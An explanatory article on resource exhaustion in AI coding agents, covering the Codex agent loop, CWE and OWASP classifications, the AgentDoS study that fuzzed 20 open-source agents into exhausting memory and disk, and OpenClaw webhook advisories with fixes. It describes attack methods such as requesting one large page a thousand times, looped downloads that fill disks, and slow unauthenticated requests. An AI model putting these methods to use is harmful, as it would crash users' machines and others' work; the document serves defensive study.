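# Resource exhaustion in autonomous coding agents, and the limits that each input channel needs

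## What resource exhaustion means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. When a user asks it why a test fails, it reads source files, runs commands, looks at the output and edits code, often with no human check between steps. The language model usually runs on a provider's servers, while the part that opens files and starts programs runs on the user's laptop, a shared development server or a rented virtual machine. The host is that machine and the program that runs the agent on it.

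Resource exhaustion means using up something finite, such as memory, disk space, processor time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for), until the agent or its machine slows down or fails. MITRE's *CWE-400*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines the flaw: a product "does not properly control the allocation and maintenance of a limited resource". MITRE notes that a memory attack on one application could slow the whole operating system, and that some products "fail open" when a resource runs out, which can compromise their security functions. On a machine that does other work, a runaway agent can therefore crash an editor, a database or a colleague's job.

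### One turn of the agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its command-line version is open source and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by one of its engineers, describes the sequence in detail.

A turn begins when input arrives. The host assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on the working directory and the user's message. This uses memory on the host and tokens at the provider. The user controls the length of the message, but whoever made an attached file controls its size. The operator of a tool server (a program that offers tools to an agent, often over the Model Context Protocol, or MCP) controls how many tools the server lists and how long their descriptions are.

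The host then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the host to do something. Most of the computation happens on the provider's machines, while the host holds a connection open and collects the text as it streams in. But a tool call of a few dozen tokens can determine how much of the host's resources the later steps use. Codex's shell tool accepts a command, a working directory and a timeout in milliseconds. The model supplies all three, though only the command is required. Unless the host imposes a maximum, the model sets how long a process may run.

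Next the host executes the call by starting a process, which may start others. A single command to run a test suite can start a compiler, a database and one worker for each processor core. These use memory, processor time, entries in the system's process table, and disk space for build products and temporary files. The amounts depend on the repository, its dependencies and the data that the tests read, so they are hard to predict from the command alone. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which Bolin describes in terms of file permissions, writable folders and network access. Such rules limit where a command may write, but not how much. The sandbox also does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

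Finally, the host captures the output, appends it to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. It may also save the output to disk in a transcript or log. The program that printed the output determines its length, unless the host truncates it. The cycle repeats until the model messages the user instead of calling another tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

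Codex resends the earlier history with every request, so the provider doesn't have to store it, but total traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. If 200 calls each add 10 KB, the final history is 2 MB, but the host has sent about 200 MB in total. Caching at the provider keeps the growth in the model's computation roughly linear. Codex also compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items, once the token count passes a threshold. That threshold protects the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, but it protects the host's memory much less. On a host that captures output whole, a command that prints several gigabytes can exhaust memory before any code counts the tokens.

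The routes by which outside data reaches the agent are its input channels, and they differ in who sets the size.

| Input channel | What the host allocates | Who sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Memory, queue space, tokens | The sender |
| Attachments | Memory or disk, and more for unpacking or decoding | The sender, or whoever made the file |
| Web pages and downloads | Connections, memory, disk | The operator of the remote server |
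| Files in the workspace | Memory, tokens | Whoever wrote the code or data |
| Command output | Memory, disk and tokens, besides what the command itself uses | The command that the model chose, and the data it runs on |
| Tool results | Memory, tokens, sometimes further calls | The operator of the tool server |

### How an agent differs from a web service

MITRE illustrates CWE-400 with conventional server software, such as a program that starts a new process for every connection or a handler that reads an entire request body into memory. A developer writes each handler in such software and can work out before deployment what one request will make the server do. After sending a response, the server can usually free whatever it allocated. The usual advice suits this kind of software. MITRE recommends strong authentication, and suggests tracking each user's request rate and blocking requests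 above a threshold.

For an agent, the request rate is a poor measure of load, because a ten-word request can start an hour of compilation and hundreds of model calls. The model also chooses at run time how many lines to read, how long to wait and how many workers to start, sometimes based on text that a stranger wrote, whereas a web developer would have set these values as constants in the code. The host tends to keep intermediate data in case a later step needs it, and may release a file or output after one turn, at the end of the session or never.

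This is a difference of degree. A continuous-integration server, which builds and tests every change to a code base, also runs long jobs in response to a short trigger, and its operators commonly set quotas for each job. But a person normally writes the build script and can estimate its needs in advance, whereas an agent writes its script as it goes. An agent's host plausibly needs both the job quotas of a build server and the input checks of a web service.

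### Hostile senders, hostile content and plain faults

Some exhaustion comes from a hostile sender who can address the agent directly, for instance through a chat channel that it answers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, describes the simplest case in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. An attacker submits an unusually large text, which increases memory use and processor load, and the application slows down or crashes. The owner of the host can respond in familiar ways, by requiring senders to log in and blocking any who misbehave.

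MITRE describes two general responses to exhaustion attacks: recognising the attacker and denying them access, or slowing all requests equally. Both fail when an honest user asks the agent to read hostile content, such as a stranger's repository, a web page or a compressed archive. MITRE warns that an attacker who impersonates a valid user can turn the first response against that user. With hostile content, the attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because the load already appears to come from the victim's account. Slowing all requests also does little if one file is enough to do the damage.

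A fault can produce the same load without an attacker. MITRE traces many exhaustion bugs to error conditions and to confusion over which part of a program should release a resource. In an agent, a test that never finishes or a log that records too much can exhaust resources. Bolin reports a mild case from Codex. The first version of its MCP support listed tools in an inconsistent order, so new prompts no longer matched the provider's cache and the model had to repeat work. A tool server can cause the same cache miss by changing its list of tools during a long conversation, whether its operator means harm or has just shipped an update. A limit on what the agent may use applies in all these cases, including the accidental ones that a filter for malicious input would miss.

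### The kinds of limit

Five kinds of limit recur in the design of such ceilings. The figures in these examples are only illustrations.

- A per-item limit is a ceiling on one message, file, download or call: the host rejects any attachment larger than 20 MB.
- A total limit is a ceiling on the sum over all items in a session, or on the whole host: the attachments of one session may occupy at most 500 MB of disk.
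- A timeout ends an operation after a fixed time: the host stops a test run, and every process that the run started, after ten minutes.
- A rate limit caps the number of events in a period: the host accepts 30 messages a minute from one sender.
- A bounded read takes in data piece by piece, counts the bytes and stops at a ceiling: the host reads a web page 64 KB at a time and closes the connection at 5 MB.

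None of these limits can replace the others. *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling*, in the vulnerability database GCVE, reproduces MITRE's narrower entry CWE-770, which covers software that places no intended restriction on "the size or number of resources that can be allocated". Size and number need separate limits. The 20 MB per-item limit alone would allow a thousand attachments totalling 20 GB, and the total limit alone would let a single file use up the whole session's allowance. A timeout doesn't cap memory use, and a process can fill memory in seconds.

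It is easy to limit a read incompletely. MITRE shows a request handler in Go that reads an entire body, and fixes it with a reader that stops at one million bytes. Checking the length that the sender declares doesn't replace this limit, because that length may be false. MITRE records a case in which a web application firewall consumed excessive memory when a request declared a large body but contained none. Reading in pieces without limiting the total isn't enough either. Another MITRE example copies data from a network connection into a file through a small fixed buffer, which keeps memory use flat but lets the disk fill.

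A limit also has to be enforced where the data cannot bypass it. The CWE-770 entry in GCVE mentions a ticket website whose menu offered at most ten tickets per purchase, while the server accepted any number. Asking a model in its prompt to keep its output short has the same weakness. Only code on the host, or the operating system under it, can enforce the limit. The entry recommends operating-system quotas such as the POSIX call `setrlimit()`, but several of its limits, including the one on memory, apply to each process separately. A command that starts fifty workers therefore gets fifty allowances, so this is a per-item limit that works without limiting the total. The entry also advises designers to specify in advance what the software should do when it reaches a limit, and to make it fail closed, so that a refused allocation leaves the system in a safe state.

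### CWE-400, CWE-770 and OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

In the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), CWE-400 is a broad class and CWE-770 is one of its children. MITRE discourages using CWE-400 to label individual vulnerabilities, so CWE-770 would be a better label for an advisory about an attachment reader with no limit. Other children of CWE-400 cover amplification, where a small input causes disproportionate work (CWE-405), excessive logging (CWE-779), and careless writing to storage that tolerates a limited number of writes (CWE-1246). MITRE describes CWE-400 as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, the only technology it lists for this weakness, but gives no figures to support this.

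OWASP's category only partly overlaps with these entries. "Unbounded Consumption", number ten in the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, applies when an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (calls to the model). It includes model theft through mass querying, which is unrelated to the health of a host. A single ordinary inference that leads an agent to run a disk-filling command fits the definition poorly, although several of OWASP's recommended measures would help against it, including size checks, timeouts and caps on total actions.

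The category probably rose from tenth to sixth place in the 2026 edition, which appeared in early August, but this rests on secondary reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the move and reproduces OWASP's chart of the changes. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also lists the category sixth, as does the security vendor Invicti, which links the rise to a new emphasis on requests that are easy to send but trigger heavy computation. Cyber Security News, however, still lists it tenth. The download page from OWASP (2026) shows no ranks, and the September announcement from OWASP (2026) mentions updated rankings but doesn't give the category's position.

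OWASP also counts money as a resource that can be exhausted. In a "denial of wallet", an attacker triggers so many pay-per-use operations that the victim cannot sustain the bill. For the safety of the host, token use matters mainly because each further model call can lead to another command, another stored result and a longer history to send, so high token use often accompanies load on the machine. A token budget that ends the agent's loop also prevents the commands that the loop would have started. However, it cannot stop a process that is already running, and a command that fills a disk may take only a few dozen tokens to issue.

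## The AgentDoS audit of 20 open-source agents

Many popular agents lack the limits described above. For *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents. In 16 of them, they found a total of 36 previously unknown flaws through which a user could exhaust memory or disk space. The researchers, nearly all at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the work as the first systematic security study of how agents manage resources. They named their testing tool AgentDoS, after denial of service (DoS), an attack that makes a system unavailable.

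The attacker in this study is a remote user with no special access who sends requests through the agent's ordinary web interface. The developers are honest, and nobody has broken into the machine. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model into doing anything that looks malicious, because downloading and summarising a file is ordinary work for an agent.

### Three resource lifecycles

Luo and colleagues sort resources by when the agent releases them, because this determines how an attacker has to spread the load.

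- Short-lived resources last for one turn. Once the agent has answered, it deletes the data, or Python's garbage collector (the part of the language that frees unused memory) reclaims it. An attacker has to exhaust the machine within a single request, for instance by making the agent load a file larger than its memory.
- Long-lived resources last until the session ends. Conversation history is a typical example. An attacker can send many modest requests, but they all have to fall within one session.
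- Full-lifecycle resources stay allocated for as long as the agent system exists, like a downloaded file that nothing ever deletes. An attacker can add to them from any number of sessions, so a limit that starts afresh with each session doesn't stop the total from growing.

A resource's lifecycle also determines which limit helps. A per-item limit suits short-lived resources, and a session total suits long-lived ones. For full-lifecycle resources, the host needs a total limit across all sessions or a rule for deleting old data. These limits aren't always enough, because sessions can run at the same time. Twenty simultaneous requests that each stay under a 300 MB limit can together need nearly 6 GB, even if the agent frees all of it a minute later. Even without an attacker, ordinary use of full-lifecycle resources eventually fills the disk.

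### A download tool with two limits

The main example in the paper is an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It limits each session to about ten turns and each download to 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that the timeout keeps a single file to about 300 MB. But the agent saves each file to disk and never deletes it. When the user starts a new session, the turn counter resets to zero and the old files remain.

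Thirty-four downloads of 300 MB would fill 10 GB of free disk space. At one download per 30-second session, that takes 17 minutes. The turn limit does little to prevent this. An attacker who used ten turns per session, saving each download under a new name so that it didn't overwrite another, would need only four sessions. Deleting each session's files when it ends would stop the attack if the sessions ran one after another, but four sessions open at once could still fill the disk. Only a limit on total disk use across all sessions would prevent both.

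The timeout is also a weak limit on file size. The 300 MB figure assumes a transfer rate of about 10 MB a second, so a connection ten times as fast could deliver 3 GB in the same 30 seconds. The simplified code in the paper also passes the timeout to Requests, a common Python library for fetching web content. Requests applies it to the wait for a connection or for the next bytes, not to the whole transfer, so a server that kept sending data would never trigger it. The same code loads the complete file into memory before writing it to disk, so on a machine with 4 GB of memory, one large file could crash the agent long before the disk filled up. A bounded read would fix both problems because it stops after a set number of bytes, whatever the connection speed.

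AutoGPT, a popular platform for building agents, had a very similar flaw. *CVE-2025-32422 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a download step with a time limit and a loop step with no limit on repetitions. A user could combine them to download files of about 100 MB until the disk was full. This is probably one of the 36 flaws from the audit, since Luo and colleagues list an AutoGPT flaw whose partly masked identifier fits. NVD's *CVE-2025-32424 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2025-32437 Detail* describe how the same loop could fill the disk with screenshots of web pages and with videos, respectively. A limit on the download step alone would not have stopped the screenshots or videos, but a limit on the disk space of the whole run would have covered all three.

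### How AgentDoS searches for flaws

AgentDoS first analyses an agent's source code for operations that could accumulate data. For each operation, it then sends requests to the running agent and refines them until the agent stops responding or the time for that operation runs out.

The first stage uses CodeQL, GitHub's tool for querying source code, to find every place where the agent performs an operation from a fixed list. The list covers adding items to Python's built-in containers (such as lists and dictionaries), fetching web content, writing to files, and parsing HTML, which can use excessive memory when the input is deeply nested.

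AgentDoS then classifies the lifecycle of each operation's data. A researcher must first identify by hand which functions handle a single chat and which delete a session. For data in memory, the classification depends on the variable that holds it. Data in a variable that exists only inside one function is short-lived. Data in a global variable is long-lived if the session-deletion code overwrites the variable, and full-lifecycle if nothing does. For data on disk, the analysis tracks the file's path through the code and checks whether a later instruction deletes the file, either after the turn or when the session ends. The researchers settled unclear cases by running the agent.

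Finally, AgentDoS discards operations that users can't influence or that already have an explicit check on the size of the data. For short-lived lists, it keeps only insertions inside a loop whose number of repetitions depends on user input, because a single insertion rarely does harm. This filtering keeps the number of tests manageable, but it probably misses some flaws, since a check on the size of each file doesn't stop files from accumulating.

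The second stage is a fuzzer, a program that feeds many varied inputs to software and watches for failures. AgentDoS has a language model write these inputs as plain English requests. Conventional fuzzers often flip random bits in their inputs, but a garbled sentence won't lead an agent to download anything. AgentDoS gives the model the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that list the available tools) and the chain of function calls that leads to the target operation. The model infers what the operation is for and writes a request that should trigger it.

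AgentDoS runs each request and scores it on how close it came to the operation and how much it consumed. The resource score *R* is a percentage of the machine's capacity:

- for short-lived resources, *R* = 100 × (peak use − initial use) / total capacity
- for long-lived and full-lifecycle resources, *R* = 100 × (use afterwards − initial use) / total capacity

Suppose an agent uses 1 GB of a 4 GB machine, rises to 3 GB during a request, and settles at 1.2 GB afterwards. The request scores 50 if the target is a short-lived resource, because the peak could crash the machine. It scores only 5 if the target is long-lived, because only 0.2 GB carries over to the next request.

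With Luo and colleagues' settings, the functionality score *F* is 1/*x* + *L*. Here *x* is the distance between the agent's actual execution path and the target operation, and *L* is the sum of a language model's ratings of the request for clarity, conciseness and relevance, each worth up to five points. The overall score is 0.5*F* + 0.5*R* − *N*, where *N* is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected that request. Subtracting *N* keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising request. Since *L* is at most 15 and *R* can approach 100, resource consumption dominates the score once a request uses a lot of memory or disk.

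AgentDoS uses a language model to improve the highest-scoring request. The model adjusts the wording based on where earlier attempts failed, until a request reaches the target operation. It then tries to increase resource consumption, and can insert links to files that the researchers prepared, including ten of about 30 GB each and a hundred of about 100 MB each. For long-lived resources, AgentDoS sends all its requests in one session so that the data accumulates. For the other two lifecycles, it opens a new session for each request. It reports a flaw when the agent becomes unresponsive while executing the target operation.

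### What the audit found

The first stage identified 2,025 candidate operations across the 20 agents. To check the lifecycle labels, the researchers ran a random 5% of the operations and observed when Python released the data. The labels were right for 95.2% of the sample, and most errors came from indirect function calls that static analysis couldn't resolve. The table shows the candidates alongside the flaws that the second stage confirmed.

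| Lifecycle | Candidate operations | Confirmed flaws | Resource exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 1,566 (77.3%) | 17 | Memory in 11, disk in 6 |
| Long-lived | 286 (14.1%) | 5 | Memory in all 5 |
| Full-lifecycle | 173 (8.6%) | 14 | Disk in all 14 |

Full-lifecycle operations are rare in the code but much more likely to be exploitable. About one in 12 led to a confirmed flaw, compared with about one in 92 short-lived operations. All 14 full-lifecycle flaws involved disk space, so files that the agent writes and never deletes are a good place for developers to start.

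By the time of publication, 15 of the flaws had CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Seven are in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. Public records can appear long after a flaw is discovered. GitHub reserved the number for AutoGPT's looped download in April 2025 and published the record in June 2026, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32422 (GCVE-0-2025-32422)* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

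Luo and colleagues used AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer from the same university, as a baseline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built it to find taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted text reaches a security-sensitive operation and may let an attacker take over the agent. Luo and colleagues gave AgentFuzz the candidate operations from AgentDoS and the same test for failure. AgentFuzz found 3 of 38 known flaws, while AgentDoS found 36. In 30 of the 35 cases AgentFuzz missed, its requests reached the operation but didn't make the agent consume enough resources. In the other five, it opened a new session for every request, so long-lived data never built up. Because AgentFuzz was designed to find a different kind of flaw, these results are weak evidence about its quality. They do suggest that a security test that only checks whether an attacker can reach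 an operation will miss most exhaustion flaws.

AgentDoS needs its refinement step to find most of the 38 flaws, but it still found 16 with refinement switched off, using only the initial requests. An honest user who happens to ask for something large may therefore trigger some of these 16.

The detection rate of 94.7% (36 of 38) may overstate the share of flaws that AgentDoS finds, because the researchers had no independent list of flaws to compare against. The 38 are the 36 that AgentDoS found plus two that the researchers found by hand in a random sample of 103 operations it hadn't flagged, about 5% of the total. If the sample was representative, AgentDoS missed roughly 40 flaws, more than it found. This estimate is very rough because it is based on two cases, and the true number could be a handful or more than a hundred. Still, 36 looks like a lower bound on the total number of flaws.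 Independent researchers can't easily check this, because the artifact package for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* contains the 20 agents and the baselines, but the AgentDoS prototype is available only to researchers who apply and pass a review.

One of the missed flaws was in SuperAGI, which lets users download files into a working directory and by default empties that directory after each chat session. The files should therefore be long-lived data, which lasts no longer than the session. But SuperAGI accepted file names that pointed outside the directory, where the clean-up didn't reach. A user could choose such a name to turn long-lived data into full-lifecycle data, which remains after the session ends. Emptying a folder removes all the leftover files only if the agent can't write anywhere else.

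AgentDoS can also miss slow growth. It spent at most 20 minutes on each operation, and could stop earlier if usage grew by less than 20 MB in three minutes. An operation that added 19 MB every three minutes would fill a 10 GB disk in a little over a day, yet AgentDoS could miss it. In the hand-checked sample, the researchers classed two operations as impractical to exploit for similar reasons, including one in RAGFlow that would have taken more than 24 hours. That judgement is fair for an attacker who wants quick results, but an agent that runs for weeks could run out of space this way without anyone attacking it.

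### What the small test machines change

The researchers ran each agent in an isolated Docker container with only the minimum hardware that its developers specified. If the developers specified nothing, the container got 4 GB of memory, 10 GB of disk space and a 64-core processor. Both the agents and AgentDoS used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Newer models might plan their tool calls differently or question an odd request, but changing the model doesn't add the limits missing from the agents' own code.

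Exhaustion is quick to demonstrate on small machines. A single 30 GB test file exceeds both the default memory and the default disk. With a terabyte of free disk, the download example would need 3,334 downloads of 300 MB instead of 34, which would take about 28 hours over one connection. The flaw would remain, since no limit stops the growth, but a 20-minute test wouldn't expose it. The count of 36 therefore applies to machines at the bottom of the recommended range, which is realistic for a cheap rented server but pessimistic for a large workstation.

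A container with a fixed memory limit also confines the damage. The researchers counted a flaw when the agent itself stopped responding, and they didn't measure the effect on other programs. An agent that runs directly on a laptop, without such a limit, has more memory available before anything fails, but it shares that memory with the editor and the browser.

### One page a thousand times, and a history the model never sees

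Luo and colleagues describe two confirmed flaws in detail without naming the products. The first is in an agent with more than 80,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub. One of its components receives a list of web addresses from the model, fetches each page and adds the contents to a list in memory. It doesn't check whether it has already fetched an address, so a user can ask for the same large page 1,000 times in one message, and the agent holds every copy until the loop ends. Python would free the memory when the function finished, but the machine runs out first.

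As with attachments, a limit on each page isn't enough. The component also needs a limit on the number of addresses or on the combined size of the pages. Skipping duplicate addresses would stop this request, but an attacker could easily get around that by serving the same page under a thousand addresses.

Checking the size of the user's message wouldn't help at all, because a short sentence is enough to request a thousand downloads. Another AutoGPT flaw shows how large the mismatch can be. NVD's *CVE-2025-32423 Detail* (2026) gives the example of a 10 KB input that makes the server use 50 GB of memory. (The audit's list of findings has what looks like the same flaw under disk exhaustion, so the split between memory and disk in the table above may be off by one.)

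The second case is an agent with more than 35,000 stars that keeps a history of each session in memory. After every turn, it adds the user's message, the model's plan and the tool's full output. If the tool is a database search and the user asks for an entire table, the agent adds the whole table to the history, and again each time the user repeats the request. The agent clears the history only when the session ends, so all of this data stays in memory until then.

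In many agents, the model's context window limits how large the history can grow, because the agent sends the history back to the model with each request and the session can't continue once it exceeds the window. Luo and colleagues found an operation in their hand-checked sample that was safe for this reason. But the agent in the second case sends the model only the most recent records, and the default number of records is zero, so the history never reaches the model or its context limit. (The simplified code in the paper would behave differently, because in Python a slice that starts at minus zero returns the whole list. The real code presumably treats zero separately.) A developer who reduces the history sent to the model, perhaps to save tokens, can remove the only limit on the host's memory without noticing. The host needs its own limit on stored history, in bytes, regardless of how much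 it sends to the model.

### Why agents keep data, and the case against strict limits

Developers can't easily predict which intermediate results a later step will need, so they tend to keep most of them. To find out what the data was for, Luo and colleagues spent about 12 hours examining 148 operations in the five best-known agents, all with data that outlasts a single turn. Among the long-lived ones, 27.4% stored the conversation for the model to use later, 35.9% kept session records for developers, such as which tools the agent had called, and 36.7% set up the session.

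Among the full-lifecycle operations, 37.9% came from tools that saved downloads and never deleted them. The other 62.1% served operational purposes such as logging each run. These are probably 11 and 18 operations, since the five agents with the most stars have 29 full-lifecycle operations together. The percentages count places in the code rather than bytes on disk, so they don't show whether downloads or logs take up more space.

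Strict limits can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, an objection that Luo and colleagues draw from their exchanges with developers and their reading of the code. An agent that reviews the literature on a topic, for example, may have to download many papers, and a tight limit could cut it off halfway. Developers have no fixed workflow from which to calculate the right limit.

Luo and colleagues recommend fitting limits to each agent's intended use and operating conditions, removing duplicate data, and monitoring resource use so that the system can alert an administrator or temporarily suspend storage when consumption looks abnormal. They cite AutoGPT, which now allows at most 100 MB per download and 1 GB per execution directory, and deletes the directory when the task ends. They call such measures effective but don't report rerunning AgentDoS on the repaired version.

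Going by the AutoGPT figures, the objection applies mostly to limits on total storage. Few research papers approach 100 MB, so the per-download limit would rarely interrupt a literature review. The 1 GB directory limit might, since it holds 200 papers at 5 MB each and a thorough review could need more. If the host refuses the next download at that limit and returns the reason to the model, the agent can summarise the papers it already has, delete them and carry on. If the disk fills up instead, the review fails anyway, and other users' work may fail too.

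The objection is much weaker for operational records. A literature review doesn't depend on the logs of last month's runs, so a host can cap or delete them without affecting the task. Yet such records account for most of the full-lifecycle operations in the sample, and some products ship without a cap. AutoGPT's container logs had no size limit before version 0.6.32, according to *CVE-2025-32425* (2026), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

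AutoGPT's limits apply to each execution directory separately, so ten simultaneous runs could still occupy 10 GB. They also don't cover files that other parts of the program write elsewhere. NVD's *CVE-2026-33232 Detail* describes such a case in versions up to 0.6.51, where a function for downloading agent files didn't require a login and left a temporary file on the server after every request. A quota on the whole installation would limit disk use in both cases.

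Luo and colleagues describe a monitoring problem they call re-delegation. An attacker can fill the disk almost to the limit and then leave. When the next honest user downloads an ordinary file, the agent fails, and that user appears responsible in the logs. An administrator who looks only at the last request before the failure will suspend the wrong account. To avoid this, the host has to record how much space each user and session currently occupies, which it also needs to do to enforce a fair total limit.

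### From web services to coding agents

Luo and colleagues chose their sample by searching GitHub for terms such as "LLM Agent" and ranking the results by stars. They kept projects that ran as web services and had active maintainers in 2025. Most of the 20 are general assistants, tools for building workflows or systems that answer questions about documents. Few are mainly for coding, and Codex isn't in the sample. AgentDoS needs the source code, so the study couldn't include closed commercial agents.

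The attackers in the audit are the agents' own users, which makes sense for a public web service whose operator doesn't know them. A developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop has no reason to attack it. The load would more likely come from hostile content or from a fault, and the audit tested neither on its own. An attacker who plants instructions in a repository also has to get the agent to follow them before it downloads anything, whereas a user can simply ask. A fault doesn't require that step. If a buggy script gives the agent a list with the same address repeated a thousand times, the effect on memory is the same as in the first case study.

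The audit also leaves out much of what a coding agent does, because AgentDoS targets operations in the agent's own Python code. A coding agent also starts compilers, test suites and other programs that allocate memory and write files themselves, and those allocations aren't among the 2,025 candidates. The audit covered only memory and disk, not processor time.

The lifecycles don't depend on Python or a web interface, so a developer can apply them to a coding agent by asking when the host deletes each thing it stores. Captured command output is short-lived if the host drops it after the turn, and long-lived if it stays in the conversation history. Session transcripts, build products and temporary files from an interrupted test run often remain on disk after the session closes. Unless something deletes them, they are full-lifecycle resources, and every new session adds to them.

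## Messages, attachments and remote media in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as Telegram, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it had several names, including Clawdbot, before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* describes an agent that connects to calendars and messaging apps, responds to emails and can run system commands on connected machines. OpenClaw does more than write code, but its host is much like a coding agent's, and is often a personal computer also used for other work.

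Outsiders could exhaust OpenClaw's memory while the host was still receiving a message or downloading an attachment. The host does both before it passes anything to the model, so a more cautious model wouldn't have helped. In the AgentDoS audit, by contrast, the attacker needed the agent to carry out a request.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 OpenClaw security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 119 concern the code that takes in messages from chat services. OpenClaw had 15 adapters for these services, each with its own checks on senders and incoming requests. Resource weaknesses, including runaway token use, make up only 3.5% of the OpenClaw weaknesses classified in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026). But five advisories from February and March 2026 show how similar mistakes can recur when separate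 pieces of code do the same job.

### How a chat message reaches the host

Many chat services deliver messages through a webhook, a web address on the user's machine. When someone writes to the assistant, the service sends an HTTP request to that address. The request has headers, which are short lines of metadata, and a body with the message, usually in JSON. The service has to reach the address over the internet, so strangers can usually send requests there too. The host checks a secret or a cryptographic signature to distinguish genuine requests from forged ones.

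Attachments often arrive as links, which the host follows to download the file. The host therefore has to limit both the data outsiders send it and the data it fetches from servers that outsiders may control.

OpenClaw's gateway, its central server process, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, according to TechRadar. A user who never opens a webhook to the internet is therefore much harder to reach. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet, but that figure doesn't show how many had a webhook enabled.

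### Webhook bodies with no limit

Before February 2026, several of OpenClaw's webhook handlers read the whole request body into memory without consistently limiting its size or the time it could take. Anyone who could reach a handler's address could send a huge body, or many at once, without logging in. OSV's *GHSA-q447-rj3r-2cgh* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory in an open-source vulnerability database, describes the flaw and the fix.

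The maintainers wrote one shared function for reading request bodies and moved eight handlers to it, including those for Google Chat, LINE, Zalo and voice calls. For Slack, Telegram and Feishu (ByteDance's workplace chat service), OpenClaw relied on libraries that read the body themselves, so the maintainers added a guard on the incoming data stream instead. For Microsoft Teams, they set an explicit size limit in Express, the web framework that handler used.

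OSV is inconsistent about which versions are affected. The description lists those before 2026.2.12, but the version range gives 2026.2.13 as the first fixed release, so 2026.2.13 is the safer choice. OSV lists no fixed release under the old package name, clawdbot, so anyone using that package needs to switch to the new one to get the fix.

The fix is a bounded read with a time limit. This pseudocode shows the general technique rather than OpenClaw's own code:

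```
read_body(request, max_bytes, max_seconds):
    deadline = now() + max_seconds
    if request.declared_length > max_bytes:   # a missing length passes
        return close_with(413)

    pieces = []
    total = 0
    loop:
        piece = next_piece(request, at_most = 64 KB, until = deadline)
        if piece is TIMEOUT:
            return close_with(408)
        if piece is END:
            return join(pieces)
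        total = total + size(piece)
        if total > max_bytes:
            return close_with(413)
        append piece to pieces
```

The function `close_with` frees the stored pieces, sends the status code and closes the connection. The codes are 413 ("Payload Too Large") and 408 ("Request Timeout"), which OpenClaw's handlers now also return. The host checks the size before storing each new piece, so the excess never accumulates. The deadline covers the whole body, unlike the Requests timeout in the AgentDoS example, which restarts whenever data arrives.

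Suppose 64 senders each start uploading a 1 GB body at once. With no limit, the host would need to hold 64 GB in memory. A machine with 16 GB of free memory runs out when each upload is a quarter complete, which takes about two minutes at a combined 125 MB a second. With a 1 MB limit, the host stores at most 64 MB, plus the 64 KB piece that each request is processing, or about 68 MB in total. If the bodies are instead just under the limit, joining their pieces can briefly double this. If the senders truthfully declare the 1 GB size, the host rejects all the uploads before reading any of the bodies.

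Even with this per-item limit, about 16,000 simultaneous requests could fill 16 GB, so the host also needs to limit how many requests it handles at once.

### Reading the body before checking the sender

The handlers for Google Chat and BlueBubbles, which connects to Apple's iMessage, were among the eight that moved to the shared function. Less than two weeks after the first advisory, another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x4vp-4235-65hg* (2026), reported that both handlers read and parsed each request body before checking whether the sender was genuine. Anyone who could reach the webhook could keep the parser busy with oversized or very slow requests. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.1.

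A slow request uses almost no bandwidth. The sender opens a connection, announces a body and then sends it one byte at a time, while the host keeps the connection open and maintains its state. A size limit doesn't help, because the body never gets large.

Since the repair in version 2026.3.2, the affected handlers authenticate the sender before they read the body, strict size and time limits apply to anything read before authentication, and shared guards limit how many requests can be in progress. The size and time limits are necessary because a host can't always authenticate first. It can check a password or token in the headers immediately, but some chat services sign the body itself, so the host has to read the whole body to verify the signature. In that case, it can only limit the size and duration of the unauthenticated read. These limits rarely interfere with ordinary messages if attachments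 arrive as links.

OSV's *GHSA-w6m8-cqvj-pg5v*, a later advisory about the Feishu handler, reports that the repair had reduced the limits before authentication from 1 MB and 30 seconds to 64 KB and 5 seconds in several handlers, but Feishu's kept the old limits until version 2026.3.24. The Feishu handler also had a rate limit of 120 requests a minute, but an attacker could stay under it. The number of connections open at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one lasts. At 120 requests a minute, or two a second, a 30-second timeout allows 60 open connections and a 5-second timeout allows 10.

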